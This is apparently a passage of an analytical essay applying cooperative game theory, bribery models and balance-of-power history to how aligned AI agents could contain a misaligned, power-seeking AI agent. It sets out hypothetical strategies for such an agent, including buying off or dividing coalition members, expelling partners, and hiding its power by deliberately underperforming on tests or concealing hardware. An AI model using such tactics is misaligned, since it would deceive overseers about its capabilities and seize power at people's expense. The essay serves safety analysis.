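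Estimates of the lag vary by subject and by test. In cybersecurity, which is closer to what a fight between AI agents would involve, the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* draws on 17 benchmarks and reports a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the larger figure may be nearer the truth. Assuming a four-month doubling, three followers would beat the leader if the lag were four to six months, but not if it were eight to ten.

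But these gaps are in benchmark scores, which measure only how well a model does a set of tasks. Power also depends on hardware, money and access, so a follower with an excellent score and a small budget may be of very little use in a conflict. The comparison also groups models by how their developers release them, which has no fixed relation to whether they are aligned. D could be an open-weight model that somebody has retrained, or an unreleased closed model that no public benchmark includes.

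A lag in months also doesn't show what a weaker model can break. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The defenders had already found the flaws and published the fixes, so the attacker didn't need to be ahead of them. It only had to act before the fixes reached users. This is evidence for the view that attack is easier than defense, and the same method would help D against any system that is slow to install patches. It would also help A, B and C against D if D's own software is out of date, which is the closest parallel so far to the forager's spear.

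## Core stability and the defector's power to buy off members

A, B and C can beat D only if all three take part, so D can avoid a fight by buying off one of them. Cooperative game theory studies which groups will form and how their members will share the gains. Its central concept, the core, is a test of whether an agreement can survive such offers.

### One prize and four agents

Suppose the four agents compete for a pool of computing hardware with a total value of 1. Any coalition with more power than everyone outside it takes the whole pool and can divide it among its members in any way. For now, assume each agent cares only about its own share.

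The characteristic function v gives the total value that each coalition can secure. Here v is 1 for a winning coalition and 0 for a losing one. The four agents have 22 units of power between them, so a coalition needs more than 11 to win. D wins with any one partner, since even A brings D's total to 13. A, B and C win together with 12. Every other winning coalition is one of these with extra members.

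A coalition blocks a proposed division if its members' shares add up to less than the coalition could secure alone, because they could leave and all do better. The core is the set of divisions that no coalition blocks. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) uses these standard definitions and notes the concept's main drawback, which is that the core may be empty.

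The core is empty here. The four agents' shares, a, b, c and d, add up to 1. To prevent blocking, a + d, b + d, c + d and a + b + c must each be at least 1. But if A and D together get 1, nothing is left for B and C, and if B and D together get 1, nothing is left for A. D must therefore get the whole prize, but then A, B and C can block by taking it.

Because the core is empty, the bidding never has to stop. If A, B and C agree to take a third each, D can offer C a half. A and B can win C back with three fifths, keeping a fifth each, but D can then offer A two fifths. However the three divide the prize, one of them gets no more than a third, so D can always outbid the alliance for that member and keep nearly two thirds. The other two can always respond by offering D's partner more, using the share D would have kept. The empty core therefore doesn't guarantee that D wins, but D has the easier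 task because it needs only one of the three as a partner, while its opponents need all three to stay together.

### The Bondareva–Shapley condition

Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently found a general test for whether a core is empty. Imagine that each agent has one unit of time to divide among the coalitions it could belong to. If coalition S runs for a fraction λ of the time, each member spends that fraction on it, and it produces λ times v(S). These fractions, called weights, are balanced if the weights of each agent's coalitions add up to exactly 1. The Bondareva–Shapley theorem states that the core is non-empty if and only if coalitions running under balanced weights can never produce more in total than all the agents can by working together full-time.

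In the example, suppose D spends a third of its time with each of A, B and C, who spend their remaining two thirds together. Each agent's time adds up to 1. Each of these coalitions wins, so their values, weighted by time, add up to 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 2/3, or 5/3. All four agents working together have only 1 to share, which is less than the smaller coalitions could claim.

Bachrach and colleagues give a quicker test for games in which coalitions either win or lose. The core is empty unless some agent belongs to every winning coalition. No agent does here, because D can win without any particular partner and the others can win without D. If D's power rose to 13, it would win alone and belong to every winning coalition. The core would then contain a single division, in which D gets everything. A, B and C are much better off with an empty core than with that division, so stability doesn't indicate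 whether an outcome is good.

### What it would cost to settle the bidding

An outside party, such as a government or the agents' developers, could try to end the bidding with a subsidy. Bachrach and colleagues introduced the cost of stability, which is the smallest subsidy that makes the core non-empty when it is paid only if all the agents stay together. The total must rise from 1 to 5/3, so the subsidy is 2/3.

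The only stable division of the 5/3 gives a third to each of A, B and C, and two thirds to D. A gets as much as C despite being weaker, because either would do equally well as D's partner. D gets the most because it has the most ways to win. A developer who secured peace with this division would give the largest share to D, the misaligned agent.

Excluding D takes a larger subsidy. Suppose the developers want A, B and C to stay together and D to get nothing. D can offer any one of them almost the whole prize, so each must already be getting 1. That makes 3 in total, of which 2 must come from outside, three times the subsidy needed to include D.

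Larger groups can require even larger subsidies. When separate coalitions never lose by merging, Bachrach and colleagues prove that the subsidy is at most √n − 1 times the prize, where n is the number of agents. This limit equals the prize for four agents and nine times the prize for a hundred. They also show that calculating the exact subsidy can be computationally intractable when agents have unequal weights, but a fast algorithm can approximate it to any desired accuracy.

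### Members that want the defector contained

All this assumes that A, B and C want hardware and don't mind who gives it to them. If each instead wants D contained and would not give that up for anything D could offer, there is no longer a prize to divide, and D cannot buy any of them off.

*Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023) analyses games of this kind, in which each agent either achieves its goal or doesn't. It proves that the core of such a game is never empty. It also proves that if a coalition can achieve all its members' goals whatever the others do, then at least one member achieves its goal in every core outcome, because otherwise the members would all leave together and do better. A, B and C share the goal of containing D and can achieve it whatever D does, so D is contained in every core outcome.

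The core also rules out the equilibrium in which nobody joins. Gutierrez and colleagues illustrate this with two agents who each control one variable and both want the two variables to be true forever. Keeping both variables false is a Nash equilibrium because neither agent can improve the outcome alone, but it isn't in the core because the two could switch together. Using the core, however, means assuming that agents can find a joint plan and bind themselves to it, and doing so is much of what makes containment difficult.

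Every member that the coalition needs must care about the goal. If the defector, D, does no harm to the principal of one such member, C, then C's goal is met whether or not D goes free. The core then includes some outcomes in which D is contained and others in which D goes free without having to pay C.

Most agents would fall somewhere between caring only about hardware and refusing every offer. With the payoffs used earlier, D must offer a self-interested C just over 8 to buy it off. If the three agents share an objective, C counts the total benefit of 30 minus the total cost of 6, so this threshold rises to 24. The payment must also serve the shared objective, so extra hardware compensates C only if C can use it to do more good than D will do harm.

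D might still be able to buy off an aligned agent by offering something the agent values, such as releasing a medical discovery or calling off an attack that D has already prepared. An agent that weighs consequences should sometimes accept, leaving aside whether D would keep its word. Alignment changes what D must offer, and the worse the harm D could do if it went free, the less likely D is to have anything good enough.

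### Spare members

If a coalition needs every member to beat D, D can win by buying off any one of them. Suppose two more aligned agents, E and F, each with a power of 4, join A, B and C. The aligned side now has 20, and any three of the five can beat D, since even the weakest three have 11. To win, D must now get three members to stand aside or two to change sides, whereas before it needed only one. If C alone changed sides, the two sides would be level at 15.

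Spare members also protect the coalition when some members fail for other reasons. When each agent had an independent 0.9 chance of holding to its goals, the coalition of three was reliable about 73 per cent of the time. With five members, any three of whom are enough, reliability rises to about 99 per cent. This advantage disappears if the five are copies of one model and D finds an offer that works on all of them.

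Spare members can even lower the total payment needed to keep a coalition loyal. In *Buying Supermajorities*, Groseclose and Snyder (1996) studied two rivals who pay legislators for their votes, where the losing side always has a last chance to lure away members of the winning coalition. They found that a coalition larger than the minimum is generally the cheapest to hold. Suppose D has 1 to spend and moves last, and the members care only about payment. With three members, D needs to buy off only one, so each must already be getting 1, for a total of 3. With five, D has to persuade three to stand aside, so paying each member 1/3 is enough, for a total of 5/3. If members might join D instead, D needs only two of them, so each must get 1/2, for a total of 2.5, still less than 3.

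But spare members can make a coalition vulnerable to bribes when agents care about the outcome and not about their own part in it. If C believes that the others will contain D without its help, it loses nothing by accepting a bribe. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019) shows how a briber can exploit this in a committee of three that decides by majority. Each member would lose an amount between 0 and 1 if the briber's proposal passed. All amounts in that range are equally likely, and only the member knows its own loss.

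If the briber approaches just two members, each knows that the proposal can't pass without its vote. To be sure of both votes, the briber must pay each member the maximum loss of 1, or 2 in total. It can spend less by publicly offering a bribe to all three. Each member then compares the bribe with its loss multiplied by the chance that its vote is decisive. Suppose members accept when their loss is below some cutoff x. The chance that exactly one of the other two accepts is 2x(1 − x), so a member at the cutoff is indifferent when the bribe equals 2x²(1 − x), which is at most 8/27. With any larger bribe, the only equilibrium is for all three to accept, so the briber can win by paying just over 8/9 in total, less than half the cost of bribing two members.

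The same method gives D's costs in the running example. D now wants members to stand aside, and each would lose between 0 and 1 if D went free.

| | A, B and C | A, B, C, E and F |
|---|---|---|
| Members D must win over | 1 | 3 |
| Total cost if offers are secret | 1 | 3 |
| Total cost of a public offer to every member | 0.44 | 1.04 |

The two spare members still more than double the cost of a public offer, but that cost is only about a third of what D would pay for the same result in secret. Secrecy makes bribery expensive because a member that can't see the other offers will suspect that D has approached only as many members as it needs. Louis-Sidois and Musolff think this explains the behaviour of the American trade union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who tampered with a jury in the early 1960s. He approached as many jurors as he could and made little effort to hide it. He also offered surprisingly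 little, and one juror was content with a promise that Hoffa would support his promotion.

D can do even better if it can make its payments depend on what everyone else does. In Dal Bó's *Bribing Voters* (2007), an outsider who can reward decisive votes differently captures a committee at no cost. In the running example, D could promise each of the five aligned agents 9 if that agent's absence proves decisive, and a penny otherwise. A self-interested agent whose absence is decisive gets 9 instead of the 8 it would have got from containment. An agent whose absence isn't decisive gets a penny and saves the 2 that joining would have cost. Standing aside is better in both cases, so all five do it. No single absence is then decisive, because one agent couldn't have beaten D alone, so D owes only five pennies in total.

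Agents that share an objective can still be bought off. An aligned agent that expects the other four to act against D could take D's money and spend it on something useful for its principal. If all five reason this way, nobody stops D. The agents would be safer with a rule against taking D's money whether or not their own help was needed, because then D couldn't lower the price by approaching more of them.

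Louis-Sidois and Musolff also consider how to make a committee expensive to capture. They recommend that the briber should need many votes and that members should differ widely in how much they mind the proposal, which makes it harder to predict who will refuse. For a given number of votes needed, adding members makes bribery cheaper. So adding agents to a containing coalition helps to the extent that it raises the number D must win over. Adding E and F helps because it raises that number from one to three.

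### What the agents left outside will do

In the game with the hardware prize, D and C can ignore how A and B react, because the winners take everything. In a real conflict, the losers might still do damage. Whether a group would gain by leaving an agreement then depends on what it expects the remaining agents to do, and game theorists have proposed several versions of the core that make different assumptions about this.

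The α-core sets the strictest condition for leaving. A group blocks an agreement only if it has a plan that makes all its members better off whatever the outsiders do. In the β-core, the outsiders choose the most damaging response and the group then replies as well as it can. In the γ-core, the outsiders split up and each does what is best for itself. Gutierrez and colleagues use the α-core for their main results, but also define a version that excludes responses that would leave the outsiders worse off than under the original agreement.

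The threat of damage can make an agreement stable. Suppose the losers can always destroy a fraction h of the prize before the winners take it. Under the α-core, a winning coalition that leaves the agreement can then count on only 1 − h. The balanced weights that produced 5/3 now produce (5/3)(1 − h), which is at most 1 once h reaches 2/5. At that point a stable division exists, in which D still gets the largest share, 2/5, and each of the others gets 1/5. This stability depends on the losers being willing to destroy part of the prize even when doing so no longer benefits them.

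Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, gives an example in which whether the core is empty depends on how agents expect those outside a coalition to act. If two agents each pursue their own ends, they get 5 each and a third agent gets 15. If the two work on a shared aim instead, they get 8 each and the third gets 5. The third agent is much like D, since it does best when the other two stay divided. If everyone expects outsiders to pursue their own ends, the third can count on 15 and the other two can count on 8 each. No outcome gives them all that much, so the core is empty. If everyone expects the worst from outsiders, the third can count on only 5, and the outcome in which the other two cooperate is stable.

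Treutlein proves that the α-core is never empty when each agent's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from all the agents. Containment doesn't meet this condition when D has a power of 10, because A's contribution is worth nothing unless B and C also contribute. The result therefore doesn't cover the case where the coalition needs every member.

### Coalitions among language models

In a hedonic game, each agent cares only about which agents are in its own group. The membership of a group fixes what each member gets, so the members have no prize to bargain over. An arrangement of agents into groups is Nash-stable if no agent would rather move to another group or be alone. It is core-stable if no set of agents would all rather leave and form a group of their own.

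An arrangement can be Nash-stable but not core-stable. Suppose the winning group always divides the hardware equally among its members. If all four agents form one group, each gets a quarter. An agent that left alone would get nothing, but C and D could leave together and get half each.

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested whether language models form Nash-stable groups. Six agents, two each from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, sorted themselves into teams to answer questions on mathematics, facts and logic. Each team's value was based on its best member in each subject, minus a coordination penalty that grew faster than team size, and the members shared this value equally. One agent could move each round, and an episode ended when no agent chose to move or after 30 rounds.

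The experiment had 2,400 episodes, split equally among six ways of choosing teams. Simply asking the agents which team they preferred led to a Nash-stable arrangement in 41.8 per cent of episodes. Telling them to reason step by step raised this to 58.4 per cent, and taking them through each team's skills, gaps, likely performance and coordination costs raised it to 73.2 per cent. With those fuller instructions, stability fell from 82 per cent with four agents to 57 per cent with ten.

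Inconsistent answers were the main cause of instability. When asked to compare the same two teams again, agents gave the same answer 64 per cent of the time under the simplest instructions and 86 per cent under the fullest. Across the five methods that involved preferences, stability rose almost linearly with consistency. In one unstable episode, an agent repeatedly joined and left the same team. Such an agent would be a liability in a containing coalition even if D offered it nothing.

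The experiment provides little evidence about bribery, however, because no agent was hostile, the formula fixed what every agent would get, and no agent could pay another. Guo and colleagues also didn't test whether two or more agents would leave together, as C and D would in the four-agent example. They used models from 2024, and current ones may well be more consistent. The most useful result for containment is that stability fell as groups grew, which suggests another drawback of adding spare members. The evidence for this is also weak, because larger groups in the experiment had more teams to choose between, while members of a containing coalition would only have to decide whether to stay.

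### States facing a stronger rival

International politics is the hardest test of these ideas, because states have armies, few shared goals and no authority above them. *System stability and the balance of power* (Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, 1989) quotes Quincy Wright's description of the balance of power as a system that keeps every state convinced that an aggressor would meet "an invincible combination of the others". The problem of whether self-interest alone can produce that combination is much the same as whether A, B and C can unite without being aligned.

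*A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) distinguishes two kinds of stability and finds conditions under which each holds. A system has system stability if no country's existence is in danger, and resource stability if no country is in danger of losing resources either. In the model, national leaders want more resources but also want their countries to survive, and before joining an alliance or a war they consider what position it would leave them in next. *Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1990) reaches a similar result with no outside mechanism to enforce agreements, but claims only that at least one such abstract world exists.

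If C looks ahead, D can offer it far fewer acceptable bargains. Suppose power itself is the prize, so that winners take the losers' power. If C helps D seize the 7 units that belong to A and B, C and D will hold all 22 units between them. If D ends up with more than 11, it can then take everything from C. C should therefore accept only a bargain that leaves D with 11 or less, which means that D gains at most 1 unit from the war. C doesn't need to be aligned to reason this way; it only needs to recognize that it could be D's next target.

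A and B could also give D that 1 unit. D would then have exactly half of all the power, and anyone who helped it gain more would be at its mercy. This arrangement is stable, but D has again gained power in return for keeping the peace. Under the theory, a self-interested A may also want D to survive, because A might one day need a partner against B and C. A balance of power among states succeeds if no country dominates the rest, but containment requires more, because D could do a great deal of harm without dominating the others.

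Weaker states often fail to combine. Some side with the stronger power, as Hendrycks warned in his textbook. Others leave the fight to someone else, which political scientists call "buck-passing". Buck-passing is self-defeating when a coalition needs every member, because the coalition fails if anyone stays out. Adding E and F protects the coalition against bribes and desertion, but also brings back the free-riding that arose against a D of 6.

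Napoleon's dealings with Prussia show how a strong power can exploit both habits. In 1805, Prussia stayed out of the fighting while Austria and Russia lost to him at Austerlitz. He rewarded Prussia with Hanover, which belonged to the British king, but within months he offered to return it to Britain. When Prussia went to war with him in 1806, Austria stayed out and the Russian army was still far away. Napoleon destroyed Prussia's main forces at Jena and Auerstedt. The powers he had beaten separately defeated him at Leipzig in 1813, when Austria, Prussia, Russia and Sweden fought on the same side.

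This is divide-and-rule, and D could do the same by promising to leave C alone while it dealt with A and B. If D then took their 7 units, it would have 17 to C's 5, and C would have no allies left. A self-interested C should refuse if it thinks far enough ahead, but the Prussian government had strong reasons to think ahead and took Hanover anyway. A shared objective would give C a second reason to refuse, but C may lack that objective if it serves a different principal, and that principal may be as short-sighted as Prussia was.

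Agents that share an objective are still vulnerable if D divides its offence into small steps. Suppose each of the three agents loses 1 from each step and would lose 2 by containing D. Stopping a single step would lose the group 6 and save it only 3, so a group that judges each step separately will stop none of them. If D also gains a unit of power with each step, it will match the coalition after two steps and exceed it after three. By then the group will have lost 9, more than the 6 it would have lost by containing D at the start.

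## Self-enforcement and the danger of the coalition turning on its members

If C helps D defeat A and B, C will be left alone with an agent twice as strong. Joining A and B carries a similar risk, because any two of the three could turn on the third once D is gone. *Coalition Formation in Nondemocracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2007) models this problem for juntas and dictatorships, where no institution enforces political bargains. AI agents with no outside enforcer are in much the same position.

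### How the final coalition forms

In the model, each individual has a fixed amount of power that everyone knows, and a coalition's power is the sum of its members' power. A coalition wins if it has more than a set share of the remaining power, which can be a half or more and is a half here. The winners expel everyone else for good. Any group with more than half of the winners' power can then expel the rest of them. When the expulsions stop, the survivors divide the prize in proportion to their power.

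Each agent looks ahead to the end of this process. Above all, it wants to survive. It also wants the other survivors to have as little power as possible, because that makes its own share larger.

A coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller coalition inside it is both self-enforcing and strong enough to expel the rest. The definition is recursive, so we apply it to the smallest coalitions first.

1. A single agent is always self-enforcing, because it has nobody to expel.
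2. Two agents with unequal powers never are, because the stronger has more than half the power and can expel the weaker.
3. Three agents are self-enforcing if the strongest has less power than the other two combined. Any two could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel its partner, so the weaker one refuses to take part.
4. For a larger coalition, we check whether any group with more than half its power has already passed the test. If one has, the larger coalition fails.

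The final ruling coalition is the least powerful one that is both winning and self-enforcing. If no smaller coalition qualifies, everyone stays. The final coalition is unique as long as no two coalitions have the same power. Acemoglu and colleagues derive this rule both from a few axioms and from a bargaining game in which randomly chosen agents propose coalitions and the others vote. If the players are farsighted, the game reaches the final coalition after at most one round of expulsions.

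In the running example, D would win with any one partner, but no pair is self-enforcing. D and two partners aren't self-enforcing either, because even the strongest two, B and C, have only 9 units to D's 10. A, B and C also win together, with 12 of the 22 units, and they are self-enforcing because even C, the strongest, has only 5 units to A and B's 7. No other coalition is both winning and self-enforcing, so A, B and C rule and exclude D.

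### Why C can't believe D

When the agents were bidding for the hardware prize, the core was empty and D could always tempt C with half of the pool, but this assumed that D would hand over the share it promised. In this model, once A and B were gone, D would have 10 of the remaining 15 units, so it would expel C and keep everything. Even an offer of nine tenths is therefore worth nothing to C, which can count on five twelfths from A and B.

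D's strength makes its promises worthless, and its inability to commit protects the weaker agents. A device that bound agents to their promises would help A, B and C act together, but it would also let D make offers worth accepting.

Human leaders have the same difficulty. Roger Myerson's *Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) is about how supporters can trust a new leader to reward them after he has won. In Myerson's account, a leader earns that trust by letting his supporters meet, so that they can depose him together if he cheats any of them. D could do something similar only by giving up its ability to overpower its partners.

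In *Too Big to Prevail*, Ke, Morath and colleagues (2021) tested whether people avoid a partner who is too strong. They put 240 participants in Wuhan into groups of four. Each group had three weak players with four votes each and one strong player with seven or nine votes, depending on the session. A coalition with more than half of the group's votes won a prize.

In one version, players made a binding agreement on the coalition and the division of the prize at the same time. In another, they formed the coalition first and divided the prize afterwards, and members with more than two thirds of the coalition's votes could impose a division. A strong player with nine votes could then take everything from a single weak partner with four, because nine of 13 votes is more than two thirds, but a strong player with seven votes could not, because seven of 11 is less.

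When agreements were binding, having nine votes instead of seven made no significant difference to how often the strong player was in the winning coalition. When the prize was divided later, the player with nine votes was in the winning coalition significantly less often than the player with seven, and earned less on average. In a third version, players could announce beforehand how they intended to divide the prize, but this didn't solve the problem for the player with nine votes.

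This is good evidence for the argument about D, because powers of 9, 4, 4 and 4 are close to those in the running example. But the experiment reshuffled the groups after every round, so nobody could build a reputation for keeping promises. An agent with a long record of dealing honestly might be more persuasive.

### When one member outgrows the others

Suppose C grows from 5 to 8 units. A, B and C now have 15 units between them and seem better placed to defeat D. But C outweighs A and B together, by 8 to 7, and could expel them both after the victory, so the coalition is no longer self-enforcing.

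With 25 units in total, a coalition now needs more than 12.5 to win. A, C and D, with 21, are self-enforcing because D's 10 is less than its partners' combined 11. B, C and D, with 22, are also self-enforcing. The rule selects the less powerful coalition, so A, C and D form the ruling coalition and exclude B. C's growth has made D a safer partner, because D can no longer expel a partner without the other's help.

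C also loses by growing, because its share of the prize falls from 42 per cent to 38 per cent. If it had stopped just short of 7, it could have stayed with A and B and taken almost half.

The table shows how other changes to the example affect the outcome.

| Change from powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10 | Final ruling coalition |
|---|---|
| None | A, B and C |
| C grows to 8 | A, C and D |
| D grows to 13 | D alone |
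| D shrinks to 4.5 | A, B and D |
| A drops out | D alone |

The fourth row means that D could get into the ruling coalition by giving up more than half its power. A and B would then prefer D to C, because D would be slightly weaker. Rulers in real dictatorships have a similar preference for weak partners. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of research on such regimes, notes that rulers often give loyalists jobs that require competence. This makes a ruler safer from rivals within the regime but the government less capable. The coalition of A, B and C likewise has little power to spare against D.

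Growth doesn't threaten the coalition if all the members grow at the same rate. But if C doubles its power every four months and A and B double theirs every eight, C will be more powerful than A and B combined in just under four months. Defeating D could also let C dominate if the members take over D's hardware. If A, B and C divide all 10 of D's units in proportion to their existing power, C gets about 4.2 and the coalition remains self-enforcing. If C gets more than 6, it will have more than half of all the power and can expel the others. Destroying D's hardware or giving it to the agents' principals would avoid the problem.

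If the three agents share an objective, C has no reason to expel A and B, however strong it becomes. But A and B must be confident that C has that objective, since otherwise they might replace one dominant defector with another. If a misaligned C would be as bad as D, then with the original payoffs A should join only if it thinks the chance that C will stay aligned is above one in five, so moderate doubt about C is not a reason to leave D free.

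### Coalitions of 1, 3, 7 and 15

When the members have nearly equal powers, Acemoglu and colleagues find that only coalitions of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on can be self-enforcing. Each size is one more than twice the size before it. Coalitions of four, five and six fail because three members can have more than half the power, expel the rest and stay together afterwards. A coalition of seven is stable because a majority takes at least four members, and no group of four, five or six would last. Coalitions of eight to 14 fail because seven members can expel the rest and stay together.

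A self-enforcing coalition also stops being self-enforcing if it gains or loses a single member. If it admits a newcomer weaker than the existing members combined, those members can expel the newcomer and return to their earlier stable coalition. If A leaves the coalition of three, C can expel B.

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate this with Stalin's Politburo, the committee at the top of the Soviet Communist Party. After the purges of the late 1930s, its membership was fairly stable until Mikhail Kalinin died in 1946 and Andrei Zhdanov in 1948, both of natural causes. A new purge followed, and Nikolai Voznesensky, another member, was shot in 1950. The sequence fits the model, but a simpler explanation is Voznesensky's association with Zhdanov's political circle, which lost its protector when Zhdanov died.

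These results are a problem for the idea of adding spare members to make bribery harder. Suppose E and F join, with powers very close to 4 but not exactly equal to B's or to each other's. A, B and E would form a self-enforcing coalition with about 11 of the aligned side's roughly 20 units, so they could expel C and F once D was gone.

With all six agents, the rule selects A, B, D, E and F, which hold about 25 of the 30 units. D's presence now makes the coalition stable. B, E and F together have only 12 units, so no three of D's partners can expel the rest, and any group strong enough to do so would itself fall apart. Adding two opponents has brought D back into the ruling coalition. Spare members therefore help against bribery only if something else, such as a shared objective, stops them from expelling one another.

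Making expulsion harder can also make a member less safe. Suppose D is gone and only A, B and C remain. Under simple majority rule, B won't join C in expelling A, because C would then have 56 per cent of the remaining power and could expel B. If expulsion takes more than 60 per cent, C couldn't expel B, so B can safely join C against A. Together B and C have 75 per cent of the three members' power, so A is safe from them only if the threshold is at least 75 per cent.

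### Other ways to define a stable coalition

Self-enforcement resembles an older concept, coalition-proof Nash equilibrium, which Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston introduced in 1987. A combination of choices is coalition-proof if no group can gain by jointly changing its choices in a way that would last. A change lasts if no smaller part of the group would then gain from a further change that would itself last.

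Both concepts disregard a rebellion that would fall apart. In a coalition-proof equilibrium, agents outside the rebellion stay in the game and don't change their choices, while in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues the winners remove them. A game may have no coalition-proof equilibrium, but in that model a ruling coalition always exists.

Like the core, coalition-proofness assumes that the agents can plan together beforehand, and it rules out the equilibrium in which nobody joins against a D of 10. But it does not account for the danger that the coalition will later expel a member, because the joining game ends once D is contained.

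Farsighted stability allows outsiders to respond. In Michael Chwe's 1994 version, a group considering a move looks ahead to the chains of moves that could follow, including moves by agents it has left behind. The group does not move if some plausible chain would leave one of its members no better off. Because this standard is cautious, it can count many outcomes as stable. In 2015, Debraj Ray and Rajiv Vohra objected to farsighted models that let a departing group dictate what the outsiders received, and in their version the outsiders keep control of their own affairs.

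Under these concepts, A and B could respond if C joined D, perhaps by offering C or D a better bargain. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues they can't, because coalitions only shrink. Their ability to respond therefore depends on whether expulsion is permanent.

### If the losers survive

Unlike a person who has been killed, an AI agent that a coalition eliminates may return from a backup and rejoin. *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation* (Jandoc, 2016) analyzes the case where the losers survive. A group that breaks up one winning coalition can then never be sure that others won't break up the next, so every winning coalition counts as self-enforcing. The agents choose among these coalitions according to what they would receive in each.

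If the winners divide the prize in proportion to their power, they choose the winning coalition with the least power. This is still A, B and C, who have 12 units, while A and D would have 13. If the winners divide the prize equally, they choose the winning coalition with the fewest members, which is D and any one partner, because each then gets half of the prize instead of a third. The partner is also safer with D than before. The other two agents are still around, so D has only 10 of the 22 units and would lose its majority if it expelled its partner. Permanently shutting down the losers is therefore part of why a partner can't rely on D's promises.

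When expulsion is permanent, A, B and C are the ruling coalition under either way of sharing. But Jandoc finds that mixing the two can make agents disagree about which coalition is best, and then the rule may not clearly determine the ruling coalition.

The model also assumes that everyone knows everyone's power. Suppose D has 10 units but seems to have only 4.5. A and B would then choose it as their partner and expel C. D would have 10 of the remaining 17 units and could expel them both. An AI agent might make itself look weaker by deliberately doing badly on tests or hiding some of its hardware. A and B can protect themselves by refusing a partner whose power they can't check, even if it appears weak.

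### What people do in the laboratory

In *An Experimental Study of Self-Enforcing Coalitions*, Jandoc and Juarez (2019) ran a simple version of the model with 132 students at the University of Hawaii. Each game had three players with powers of 20, 35 and 45. Any two could expel the third, but the stronger of the two could then expel the weaker and take the whole pot, which was usually $5. Farsighted players should therefore all stay together. Each session had 14 or 15 games, and players changed groups after each game.

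All three players stayed together in about 30 per cent of the early games and 40 per cent of the later ones. In the first few games, more than half of the groups ended with one player taking everything.

The weakest player was often too trusting. It accepted about 39 per cent of the partnerships that stronger players proposed, according to figures in Jandoc's dissertation, and the stronger partner then expelled it in at least 70 per cent of cases. These offers were profitable for the stronger player. A player with a power of 35 could expect $2.84 from proposing a partnership with the weakest player, compared with $1.80 from proposing that all three stay together.

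This matters because D needs only one partner. If A, B and C each had an independent 39 per cent chance of accepting D's offer, at least one would accept about 77 per cent of the time. Under the theory, the weak are protected only if every member the coalition needs can see through the offer.

Jandoc classified 44 per cent of the players as mainly following the theory and 23 per cent as shortsighted. The other 33 per cent mostly exploited the shortsighted players. As players gained experience between the early and later games, the shortsighted group shrank from 29 to 19 per cent and the group following the theory grew from 41 to 55 per cent.

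Higher stakes may also have helped groups stay together. Close to 70 per cent did so when the last game was for $50, compared with about 30 per cent when it was for $20. The difference between the $50 sessions and all the others was not statistically significant when Jandoc and Juarez compared whole sessions, but it was significant in a regression on individual games.

AI agents may look further ahead than students playing for $5. But they would have little chance to learn from experience if the first mistake left D in control.

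### Reasons a dominant agent might hold back

The argument that C can't trust D assumes that D would gain by expelling C. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) argues that even a misaligned AI far stronger than everyone else may have reasons not to take everything. Thompson's model is about an AI that wants resources that humans produce, but the same logic could apply to how D treats weaker agents.

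Suppose the AI gets S by seizing everything now. Its victims then have less reason to produce, so it gets only a smaller amount, s, in each later period. If it instead taxes them moderately, it gets T in every period. Let δ be the value it places today on one unit in the next period. Taxing is the better choice when δ(S − s) is at least S − T, because the future loss from seizure then outweighs the immediate gain. If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the AI should tax when δ is at least 0.5. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

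The AI may also restrain itself if people can escape to a rival AI that takes less. It might even make a binding commitment, such as a limit on its share, because people who feel secure will produce more. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if nobody can punish the AI, nobody can escape it, and it cares little about the future.

If this is right, C has less to fear from D, so D can recruit it more easily. A restrained D would do less harm but would be harder to unite against. However, even on this argument, C can expect only what D finds it profitable to leave, which could be far less than D promised, and C already expects five twelfths of the prize from A and B. If nobody can enforce a limit that D sets on itself, that limit is no more reliable than D's other promises.

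Restraint also depends on C being more useful to D as a partner than as hardware. Thompson argues that a superintelligence would gain by leaving routine production to humans and using its own capacity for harder work. The argument is less convincing for C, because D could run copies of itself on C's hardware. The threat of containment could also make D less patient, since an agent that expects to be shut down next month has little reason to protect next year's income.

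Aligned agents have a further reason to refuse. Thompson's restrained AI still takes whatever it profitably can from people. He applies the same reasoning to an AI that enslaves humans and looks after them to keep them productive. D could make C richer and still treat C's principal this way.

Thompson also considers an AI that has only one chance to take what people produce. If people make no more than they need to survive, the AI may have to pay them in advance to produce anything else. D could likewise pay C first, so that C doesn't have to trust D to pay later. But if the payment is hardware, D can take it back once A and B are gone. D's most believable offer is something it can't take back, such as publishing a cure for a disease, which would appeal most to an agent that cares about people.

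## Detecting the defector and agreeing on who it is

So far, A, B and C have known that D is the defector. Real agents would have to find this out, which involves three tasks. Suppose computing time goes missing from a cluster that all four agents share. First, someone has to notice the loss. Second, someone has to trace it to D, which may have logged in with B's password. Third, A, B and C have to agree that D is responsible, because the coalition needs all three of them and C won't act against D if it believes B took the computing time.

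Boehm's foragers handled all this by gossiping in small bands. AI agents may have to find one defector among thousands of strangers.

### One report against a rare defector

Suppose one agent in a group of 1,000 is a defector. A monitor (any agent or program that checks the behaviour of others) flags 95 per cent of defectors and 1 per cent of innocent agents. If it checks all 1,000, it will probably flag the defector, but it will also flag about ten of the 999 innocent agents. The probability that a flagged agent is the defector is therefore 0.95/(0.95 + 9.99), or about 9 per cent.

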